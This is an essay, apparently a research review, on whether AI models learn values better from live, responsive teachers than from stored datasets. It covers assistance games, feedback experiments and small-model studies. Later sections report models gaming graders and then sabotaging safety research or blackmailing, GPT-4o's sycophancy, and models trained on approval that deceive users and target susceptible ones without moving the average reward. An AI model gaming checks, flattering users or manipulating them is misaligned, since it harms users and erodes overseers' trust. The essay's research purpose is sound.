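*Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two kinds of training. It studies *inoculation prompting*, in which, during training, developers add an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, hoping the model won't behave that way without it. When the exact instruction reappeared in a test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and about 21.8% if it had trained on another model's. When the test instructions were only similar, training on its own responses removed the misalignment.

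Using a model's own responses substantially reduced this kind of misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. The comparison tested only the effect of who wrote the responses, so it can't show whether feedback that depends on those responses would help.

The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. When they repeated the experiment with medical data, stopping early prevented the spread of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

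## When must a learner ask what its teacher values?

In the shipping experiment, thousands of example decisions fitted both the charter and the profit motive, and a few that fitted only one strongly affected which motive the models followed. This makes sense if learning a value is a kind of inference. The learner starts with several guesses about what its teacher values, and each of the teacher's judgements makes some more likely and others less.

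### Truthful or pleasing?

Suppose a learner gives a 50% probability to each of two guesses about what its rater values, "be truthful" and "say what pleases". It then sees a thousand comparisons in which the truthful answer is also the more pleasing one. Both guesses predict the same choice every time, so the learner still gives each a probability of 50% at the end.

The next comparison is between an unwelcome truth and a pleasing falsehood. The rater picks the answer that fits her values 90% of the time. Here she picks the truth, which had a 90% chance if she values truth and a 10% chance if she values being pleased. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she values truth rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A second judgement that agrees raises the odds to 81:1, or about 99%.

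A value is *identifiable* from a dataset only if rival values would have produced different data. Identifiability is also a problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers people's goals from what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different goals are generally consistent with the same behaviour.

The learner in the example doesn't need a live teacher. Two conflicts stored in a file would take it to 99%, just as two answers from a person would.

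But which conflicts matter depends on what the learner believes. Suppose it had a third guess, "be truthful except about people's own work", and both conflicts were about history. If the three guesses started equally likely, "be truthful" and the new guess are now tied at just under 50% each. A developer who had thought only of the first two guesses would have no reason to include a comparison about a bad poem, but a teacher who saw the learner praise one would know that such a comparison was missing.

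Whether a learner must ask what its teacher values also depends on what the learner is doing. The exception for people's own work does no harm until someone asks the learner to review a poem they wrote. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that people often define rewards and collect demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what information would help the learner.

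When a neural network's data fit two values equally well, something else determines which one it learns, as the charter documents did in the shipping experiment. The network doesn't keep both as equally likely guesses, and the teacher may not know which one it learned.

### Choosing the question

In *active preference learning*, the learner chooses which comparisons to put to the teacher. It can estimate how many bits of uncertainty each answer would remove. Answers to the thousand easy comparisons would remove none. The answer to the first conflict would remove 0.53 bits on average, and the answer to the second only 0.21, because by then the learner can largely predict it.

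*Learning Preferences* (2022) recommends this approach for robots because a comparison carries much less information than a demonstration. The learner can also choose whom to ask, a problem that *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) examines. In the example, a rater who is right only 60% of the time would provide 0.03 bits of information at the first conflict instead of 0.53.

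An answer can be informative without improving the learner's choice. Suppose the learner is 90% confident in "be truthful" and acts on whichever guess is more likely. One more judgement from the first rater can't improve its choice. If she picks the truthful answer, the learner keeps its current guess, and if she picks the pleasing one, the odds return to 1:1. Two more judgements would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 90% to 97.2%, because two for the pleasing answer would reverse the odds. A learner that considers only the next question would therefore stop asking too soon.

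In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have a robot decide when to ask as well as what to ask. It chooses easy questions about pairs of actions and asks them sparingly, based on how useful the answers are likely to be.

Active learning doesn't always need a live teacher. A learner could choose from a large store of comparisons that people have already judged, as long as the store includes the conflict it needs to learn about.

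### A game between teacher and learner

Some AI safety researchers once considered inferring human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to pursue them. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* calls this plan very naive and says people recognised its problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning this way. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might conclude that coffee is valuable and want some for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less well than one who stops to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

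Their alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (also called an *assistance game*), has two players, a human and a robot. The human knows what she wants, represented by one or more numbers θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the game doesn't reward either activity directly.

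In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each instead lowers the value of her own items by 0.02, to 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

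The same reasoning shows when she should switch from making two staples to making one of each. Two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by the robot's 50 of each is worth 51. These are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

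A teacher who knows that a learner is learning from her acts differently from an expert who is just doing the task. In a cooking game described in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes does best by waiting, even though it wastes a turn, because adding an ingredient could suggest the wrong recipe to the learner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of goals. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator visited the rewarding places, and the robot did significantly better afterwards. A program played the human in both cases, so the experiment shows how people should teach but not whether they teach that way.

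The robot in this game has one value from the start, which is to serve whatever the human wants. It learns only what the human wants and never acquires the human's values as its own. Assistance games therefore address how a learner can find out what its teacher values, but they assume that it already cares and will continue to care.

### Learning first or learning while helping

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and collaborators compared assistance with the more usual approach of learning a reward first and acting on it later. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah described a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is still at the office. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A system that has to finish learning before it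 acts can't make this plan, because its plans can't include a question.

An assistant can also limit itself to questions whose answers affect what it will do. A household robot whose only goal was to learn Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if aliens landed. The answer is part of what she values, but she will probably never need the robot to know it.

An assistant can learn from what people do while it is helping them. If it sees Alice gathering ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl now, whereas a system that finishes learning before it helps would have to watch her bake the whole pie and help with the next one.

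Shah's group proved that learning a reward first is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, in which all communication happens before any action. Alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't bring the benefits of unrestricted assistance if the planner still can't take future answers into account.

Shah separates what a system does from how developers train it. Developers could use stored human feedback to train a model that asks good questions once it is in use. A model trained on scripted feedback can therefore still be responsive to the people it helps, and one trained on responsive feedback can turn out to be unresponsive in use.

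The comparison assumes assistants that reason perfectly, which takes too much computation in practice because they would have to track the probability of every reward that Alice might have. Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for building in *Minecraft*, where there are about 10^400 possible goals, and it helped real players and learned from their corrections. But a player's goal there is a particular building, and a mistake about a building is much easier to correct than a mistaken idea of honesty.

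### What praise means

Feedback from real people also depends on how well the learner is doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, and the researchers looked at how people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

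On average, people praised this step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it when it didn't. Those whose dog had been bad gave it an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been passable and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The last two groups did not differ significantly.

MacGlashan and colleagues model responsive feedback as the *advantage* of an action, its value minus the value of what the learner usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the first, the teacher praises the second, because its advantage is about 4. Once the learner has switched to the third, the teacher criticises the second, because its advantage is now about −5. Praise for the best action also fades towards zero as the learner adopts it, because it is no longer better than what the learner usually does.

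A learner that takes feedback as a fixed measure of an action's worth can misread its teacher. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback in roughly this way. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the robot lowered its estimate of staying still until it fell below its estimate of moving forward.

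If a method treats feedback as an advantage, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still. The robot learned five behaviours with this method, each in under two minutes. One of the researchers did all the training, so this demonstrates the method but isn't a fair trial of it. Still, TAMER failed even though the robot had a live, attentive teacher who responded to what it did, which suggests that responsive feedback doesn't help when the learner misinterprets it.

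*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested what people intend by their feedback. Suppose a woman gives her dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. If the dog takes the biscuits as a sign that it is going the right way, it will reach the house. If it only wants as many biscuits as possible, it will walk back and forth forever, because stepping back lets it earn another biscuit for stepping forward again.

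The researchers had 39 people reward or punish virtual dogs for individual steps, and 36 of them gave feedback that created at least one loop a dog could exploit like this. One six-step loop through a forbidden garden earned an average of 1.20 points, more than the 1 point for the best single treat. The results were about the same when the researchers replaced the mixed scale with only physical rewards and punishments, or only praise and scolding.

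Other participants taught a dog that researchers had programmed to improve. These participants tracked its ability closely and gave smaller rewards as it got better. After seven perfect days, the six-step loop no longer clearly gave the dog a net gain, but people were still rewarding the correct steps along the way. They seem to have meant the rewards more as confirmation that the dog was right than as an incentive.

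People interpret punishment as a message too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. This fits Grusec and Goodnow's view that a child has to understand a parent's message before she can accept it.

Training virtual dogs is very different from moral education, but the results suggest a problem with stored feedback. A rating of "good" may have meant "better than you usually do", and this stops being true when the learner improves. Preference comparisons partly avoid the problem, because the rater sees both answers together and doesn't need to know how well the model usually does.

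### When the learner misreads its teacher

These methods all rely on a model of how the teacher's behaviour relates to her values, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the rater in the first example values truth, but flattery about her own work sways her so much that she picks the truthful answer only 40% of the time. The learner still assumes she picks the answer that matches her values 90% of the time. If she picks the pleasing answer in six of ten comparisons about her work, a learner that started at 50/50 becomes about 99% confident that she values being pleased. More questions of this kind will probably make it more confident. This is one way that real users could teach a model to flatter them.

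A learner that is wrong about what its teacher values can't correct the error just by observing more behaviour. Someone who keeps losing at chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. In experiments Shah described on the podcast AXRP (2020), a system inferred both a person's goals and how the person planned, without further assumptions. Together, the inferred goals and planning reproduced the person's behaviour, but when the system pursued the inferred goals, it earned about zero reward on average. To do better, it needed extra information about how people plan or what they want.

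Mistakes can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the learner understands them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites work by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which people's biases sometimes revealed more about their goals, but a wrong model of those biases led to poor inferences.

People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were learning which of several options was best while a robot tried to help them. The robot improved results for most of these learners when it took their learning into account, but it could do worse than no help when it assumed they already knew the best option.

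*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slight errors in an inferred reward can make an assistant harmful. It proposes that an assistant should instead increase a person's *empowerment*, roughly her influence over what happens next. The assistant can do this without a model of what she wants, but it doesn't help the assistant decide, for example, whether to tell her that her poem is bad.

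### When asking changes the answer

There may also be no settled preference to discover. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want is itself an intervention.

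Making a choice also often leads people to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. This complicates active learning, because a learner tends to ask about cases where it is uncertain, and the person may be uncertain about some of them too. An assistant that asks a new writer whether she prefers frank or gentle criticism may help create the preference it then records.

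The original assistance game can't represent this because θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences vary from one round to the next and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind. But its model fixes all the preferences before play starts, so the assistant can't alter them. If it could, changing what people want might be easier than giving them what they originally wanted.

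Kanwal and Tran would make this influence the central problem. They want developers to measure how AI systems change people's preferences over time, and to ensure that the changes don't come from manipulation and that the people affected would accept them on reflection. This gives a learner much less definite guidance than θ does, because people can disagree about which changes are acceptable.

The objection is weaker for broad values than for passing wants. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, and a person who values honesty will probably still value it when the question is worded differently. But she may not have settled how honesty applies to a case she has never considered. A stored judgement about such a case records only the answer she gave to a particular wording on a particular day. A learner with a live teacher can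 ask again later in different words, which would at least show whether there is a stable answer to learn.

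## What changes when someone answers the model instead of a script?

A live teacher helps only if the replies are good and the learner can learn from them. The cleanest tests use very small language models, because researchers can train one from scratch on about as many words as a child hears, then choose who replies to it and how.

### Small models with a teacher

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Once Upon a Time* that a child has heard between 100 million and a billion words by the age of 13. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a small student model could learn from a larger teacher model. Under the rules in *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the student could read at most 100 million different words, including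 the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own. The teacher could score or rewrite the student's text, but it could not reveal the probabilities behind its own choice of words, because the student could then have copied it directly.

The organisers also built a baseline. Their student model, based on the design of OpenAI's early GPT-2, read the first half of a passage and continued it. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then learned to imitate the corrected passage and to prefer the teacher's version to its own. This process ran for 20 rounds, so the teacher's later corrections applied to text the student wrote after learning from earlier ones.

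The teacher made little difference to the overall score, which averages tests of language with tests of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report scores of 37.3 for the track's baseline and 37.6 for its winner, compared with 36.2 for a GPT-2 model that had only read text. The best text-only baseline scored 43.5, largely because its network was better designed, so on these tests network design mattered much more than having a teacher. But only four participants entered the track, so they can't have tried many of the ways a teacher might help.

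Mayer Martins and colleagues trained the winning student model to tell stories. It repeatedly continued the same fairy-tale opening, and the teacher marked each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these marks with a bonus for length. After this training, a student pretrained on 90 million words got better marks than one pretrained on 500 million words without the storytelling training. The researchers conclude that a million words of interaction were as effective as 410 million words of pretraining.

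That comparison favours interaction. The million words can't include the student's own stories, because it wrote about 331,000 stories. The teacher that judged the improvement was also the one whose marks the student had practised to raise. On separate tests, the student that had read the most became somewhat better at keeping track of which objects are where (from 30.3% to 33.1%) and otherwise changed little. A student that had read only 20 million words learned to tell longer stories, but they still received almost no marks. It apparently knew too little to benefit from the marking.

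A mark measures how good a student's story is but doesn't show the student how to improve it. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes ContingentChat, a method in which the teacher demonstrates a better reply instead. Before this training, the student model had read 100 million words and could write grammatical sentences, but it could barely hold a conversation. When the researchers asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied, "What's the matter?" The student then wrote the next turn in transcripts of telephone calls, the teacher rewrote each turn, and the student learned to prefer the rewritten version.

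The best of the resulting models scored 0.496 on a combined measure of cohesion, compared with 0.425 for a model without a teacher. Human raters found most dialogue of this kind grammatical and cohesive, but not concise, appropriate or coherent. The student models learned to sound more like people in a conversation but didn't get much better at responding to what the other speaker said.

The "zone of proximal development" in the title is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can manage only with help. Salhan and colleagues tried to keep the student in this zone with a second teacher that adjusted the difficulty of its language, and found little further gain. This is weak evidence against adaptive teaching because the second teacher worked through the levels of a standard scale for language learners in a preset order, regardless of what the student had learned. It was also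 a different, smaller model.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) compared training on stored examples with training on rewards for a model's own replies. The model was first trained on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. In the main test, it could then tell a child's real reply to a caregiver from an unrelated reply of the same length 64.3% of the time. Preference training on stored pairs of this kind raised its accuracy to 68.4%. Four kinds of reward for the model's own replies, such as scores from a larger model, each lowered accuracy slightly from the original 64.3%, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. Neither approach improved results on formal grammar tests.

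The stored pairs had exactly the same form as the test, which gave them an advantage. Training with rewards was also unstable, and the researchers had not searched for good settings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against these four rewards than against interaction in general.

For 2026, the BabyLM organisers merged the interaction track into the text-only tracks, where teams may still use a teacher. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the interaction track had too few entries and that none had beaten the models in the main text-only track.

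### Which replies help with grammar?

Parents rarely correct a small child's grammar, but their other replies may still carry information about it. Every child hears many kinds of reply at once, so it is hard to tell which kind helps. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) used language models to study the kinds of reply separately. They trained reward models on recorded family conversations to predict how a parent would react to a sentence, then used each reward model to train small language models previously trained only on speech to children.

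The table shows how each reward changed the probability that a sentence the model wrote was grammatical, in percentage points.

| Parental reaction that earned a reward | After reading 1 million words | After reading 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging what the child said ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
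| Replying warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Adults presumably reuse a child's sentence structure more often when it is correct, so rewarding reuse favours correct sentences even though parents aren't trying to teach grammar. Staying on topic is closer to what most people mean by being responsive, yet rewarding it did the most damage. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents often stay on topic to repair a mistake. If a girl says "He goed home" and her father answers "Yes, he went home", he stays close to what she said because he is correcting it. She hears the correct verb as well as his interest. The language model received only a score, which could signal approval but didn't include a correction.

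None of the rewards reliably improved the models' ability to tell a grammatical sentence from a slightly ungrammatical one. The models may have learned to avoid risky sentences rather than learned more grammar. But warm replies made their sentences longer, and on-topic replies led to a wider vocabulary than the other rewards did, so a reply that doesn't improve one skill may still improve another.

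### Tasks, graders and simulated users

Large language models also practise with something that responds to them, but it is usually software. Barber and Denain describe these training environments in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, drawing on what 18 people in the industry told them. An environment might be a copy of a holiday rental website in which the model can click and type. A task adds an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a grader that scores the result. The grader may run tests, compare the result with a stored answer, or have another model judge it against written criteria.

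Developers write all of this in advance, but the model's clicks determine what it sees next and how it scores. Developers adapt the training to the model by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. They generally want tasks the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task when the model solves it about 70% of the time.

A simulated user is a program that plays a customer or a pupil, so it can react to what the model says as well as what it does. In a very simple example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user responded to 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems by pointing out a step that seemed to contain an error, without correcting it. A model revised the solutions in response and then trained on the revisions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated user was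 reliable because people had already marked the faulty step in each solution.

Graders test only what their builders thought to check. A program that solves the problem and one that just contains a list of the expected answers earn the same reward if they pass the same tests, although any programmer who read the second would object. The people Barber and Denain heard from consistently named this kind of exploitation as a top concern. One described a model that might copy the solution from a later version of the code it was supposed to repair.

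Motives are harder to check than results. A simulated customer can complain about a rude reply, but if the reply is polite, the simulation can't distinguish a considerate model from one that has learned that politeness scores well. A human customer often couldn't either, but one who became suspicious could ask the model why it acted as it did, watch how it behaved elsewhere, and change her mind about what deserved a reward. A scripted user does these things only if someone wrote them into the script.

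### When cheating spreads

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit graders on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research, which the graders had never rewarded. The same broad misconduct can follow narrow fine-tuning, but here it came from rewards for the models' own actions.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, which included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misbehavior did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

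The obvious remedy is to repair the graders, and models trained on a repaired version of the tasks behaved better. Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere only about as much as models that had never cheated. This was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tried, but it may not work for every model, since another group that repeated the experiment with different models found no measurable benefit.

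Where the remedy worked, graders had rewarded the same kind of cheating in both groups of models, but the rules allowed it in only one group. A model that learns to break rules when doing so is rewarded has learned something much more general than one that learns to do what its instructions allow. Passing a test doesn't show which of these a model has learned.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the harmless interpretation in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploiting graders as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards it praised the practice and defended this view in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association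 between cheating and misconduct that they were supposed to break. As in the shipping experiment, asking the model for its opinion would have given the wrong impression of what it had learned.

### Learning from conversations with users

Real users often point out problems that no grader checks for. Jin and colleagues classified user messages in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again with some kind of feedback, such as asking for more detail. After the fifth turn, that share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages contained praise.

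The researchers turned these conversations into training data in two ways. In the first, a model revised an unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's next message, then learned to prefer the revision to the original. In the second, the model summarised what each user seemed to like and wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary picked the best and worst. The second method won 77.9% of comparisons on a standard chat benchmark, adjusted for length, more than any method they compared it with. They had to filter the data carefully because many real messages are poor guides to a good answer.

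These users had been talking to ChatGPT, not to the model being trained. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from a Llama model, so a user's complaint may be about something the new answer doesn't contain.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes something closer to a live exchange, in which models are trained directly on their conversations and the user's next message serves as information about the previous answer. The hope is that a model could keep improving in general and adjust to each user without anyone labeling the answers.

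### When users reward flattery

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model much too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

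Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer just after reading it, since they may not find out for months whether the advice turned out well.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users asking for help with everyday matters. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users, for instance by saying that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

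A simple calculation shows why such behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose an honest answer earns an average approval of 0.7 from every user, while a manipulative answer earns 1.0 from the susceptible 2% and 0.2 from the rest. A model that manipulates everyone averages only 0.216, so training will discourage that. But a model that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.706. The reward from those users is 0.3 higher than for an honest answer, which is a strong incentive, but a developer who watches the overall average sees an improvement of less than 0.01.

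Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety training and having another model filter out bad answers. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler kinds of manipulation. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided how susceptible they were. The results therefore show what a model will learn if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are.

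A model that learns from a live user can earn more approval by changing the user's judgement, which it can't do with a stored dataset. Old comparisons may favour flattery if the original raters did, but the model can't make them favour it more. A fixed reward model is less secure, because the model can search for answers that it overrates, though it can't create new mistakes in the reward model's judgement. With a live user, the model can find out which praise she already likes, and it can also make her more dependent on praise or more confident in a bad plan, so that she approves of answers she would once have rejected. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is at least to serve what the human wants, but training on approval rewards the model however it gets that approval.

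This objection applies even to careful responsive feedback, because a teacher can't respond to a learner without being open to its influence. Developers can, however, control how much of her judgement the learner can influence. For example, they could have someone other than the user rate the answers, or ask the user again once she knows how the advice worked out. Both would delay the feedback, and it was immediate feedback that helped infants babble. But delayed feedback is probably a better guide to honesty if the model can't sway the person giving it.

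### Who should answer?

To help, a responder has to know something the learner doesn't. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had 13 models take turns as student and teacher on mathematics, programming, language puzzles and visual puzzles. Each student got up to ten attempts at a problem. Many students improved just by retrying. In mathematics, students solved an average of 43.9% of problems this way, 48.6% when they wrote feedback for themselves, and 60.5% with the best teacher for each student. Across the four kinds of task, the best teachers added 9 to 17 percentage points over retrying alone.

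The researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which makes teachers look somewhat better than they would in practice. Even so, the choice of student affected the gains more than the choice of teacher did. This fits the storytelling experiment, where the student that had read least gained almost nothing from its marks. No one trained the students on the feedback, so it helped only during the conversation, and the experiment can't show whether they would have kept what they learned.

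A knowledgeable mathematics teacher can be easily flattered without doing much harm, because the answers are still right or wrong. Honesty and kindness have no answer key, so the teacher's independence matters much more. If the learner can persuade her to approve of a lie, its best strategy is to do that instead of learning to be honest.

The teacher also needs to care why the learner acted as it did. The best evidence for this comes from the experiments on cheating, where models that acted similarly and received similar rewards behaved differently elsewhere, depending on whether they had permission to cheat. But the researchers gave that permission in a fixed instruction, so they did not test a teacher who asks the learner for its reasons. A direct test would give two models the same tasks and rewards and have a teacher discuss with only one of them why it had acted as it did. The teacher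 would have to be careful not to reward the explanations she liked best, because the model could learn to produce those too.

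## Do static datasets and scripted environments amount to deprivation?

Deprivation is the absence during development of input that a species normally receives and relies on. A kitten raised in the dark is deprived of light, but a mole is not, because moles normally live in the dark. A model that learns from a file of stored answers has no teacher to ask about the reasons for them, but this does not by itself make it deprived, because language models have no normal upbringing to compare theirs with. We therefore have to ask whether they lack the same things as deprived children and animals, and whether they rely on those things in the same way.

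### How close is the comparison?

The table compares the conditions in the orphanage and animal studies with two common ways of training a model.

| Feature | Deprived children and animals | Fixed dataset | Scripted environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and variety of input | Usually little of either | Vast in pretraining, often narrow afterwards | Often narrow |
| Contingency | Few responses, or events unrelated to behaviour | None, except that corrections depend on the model's errors | Yes, within what the builders anticipated |
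| Control over events | Little | None | Yes, within the same limits |
| Inborn expectation of care | Present | Absent before training | Absent before training |
| Sensitive periods | Present for some abilities | Uncertain for values | Uncertain for values |
| Recovery | Often partial | Retraining, or return to a saved copy | Retraining, or return to a saved copy |

The clearest difference is in the amount of input. Pretraining gives a model far more language than any child hears, whereas the children in Romanian institutions had few adults to talk to. A lack of variety is a fairer complaint. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson compares machine learning to an old-fashioned schoolroom where pupils are rapped on the knuckles for wrong answers, and objects that the models encounter the world only through questions and answers. Stinson contrasts them with the "digients" in a Ted Chiang story,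 digital creatures whose owners spend years raising them and let them play in the real world in a robot suit. The schoolroom comparison fits models of GPT-4's time better than current ones, which also practise on simulated websites and computers.

Those practice environments are less scripted than their name suggests, because they respond to the model's actions. A model in one of them is more like the monkeys whose levers delivered treats than like their yoked partners.

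Learned helplessness is a better warning about random rewards than about fixed datasets. A yoked animal keeps acting even though its actions don't affect what happens to it. A model in supervised fine-tuning also lacks control, but it takes no actions. A closer equivalent would be a model that writes its own answers and is rewarded at random. In simple reinforcement learning, the effects of such rewards cancel out on average, and the model drifts without learning anything.

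Infants are also born expecting social contact. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* reports that newborns prefer their mother's voice and can recognise stories she read aloud before they were born. Newborns therefore learn some of their expectations in the womb, but the readiness to learn them is inborn. By two months, infants and mothers take turns making sounds, with little overlap. A neural network with random starting weights has no built-in preference between a human voice and static. After pretraining, it will predict that an answer follows a question, but this doesn't mean it needs an answer.

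It is harder to judge whether models have sensitive periods. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, suggest that the window for giving a model deep values may have closed by the end of pretraining, and they cite encouraging results from using human feedback earlier. But Claude models behaved much better when they were trained on stored examples after pretraining, and in the shipping experiment a few contrary decisions undid most of the effect of the charter documents, so the window seems to stay open. Aydin and colleagues could reply that values that change so easily were never deep. To settle this, researchers would have to teach the same values early to one model and late to another, then put both under the same pressure.

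Recovery also differs, because the kittens and the foster children recovered slowly or unevenly, while a developer can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage.

### Proposals to raise AI like a child

Aydin and colleagues want developers to "raise" models rather than train them. Developers now give a model most of its abilities first and align it with human values afterwards, which they liken to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experience of a single first-person narrator. The model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the text of the novel. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, and it would learn simple definitions of honesty before encountering dilemmas in journalism and medicine. They hope that if all of a model's knowledge passes through the same narrator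 as its values, the two will be hard to separate.

None of this requires anyone to respond to the model. Aydin and colleagues say they are not calling for interactive training from the start, because a model has to acquire basic language first. Their plan is to give the model a better script. The conversations with the grandfather would be written in advance, and the model would learn to predict them. An existing language model would do the rewriting, so a model whose values are easy to subvert would produce the training data for one whose values are supposed to be harder to subvert.

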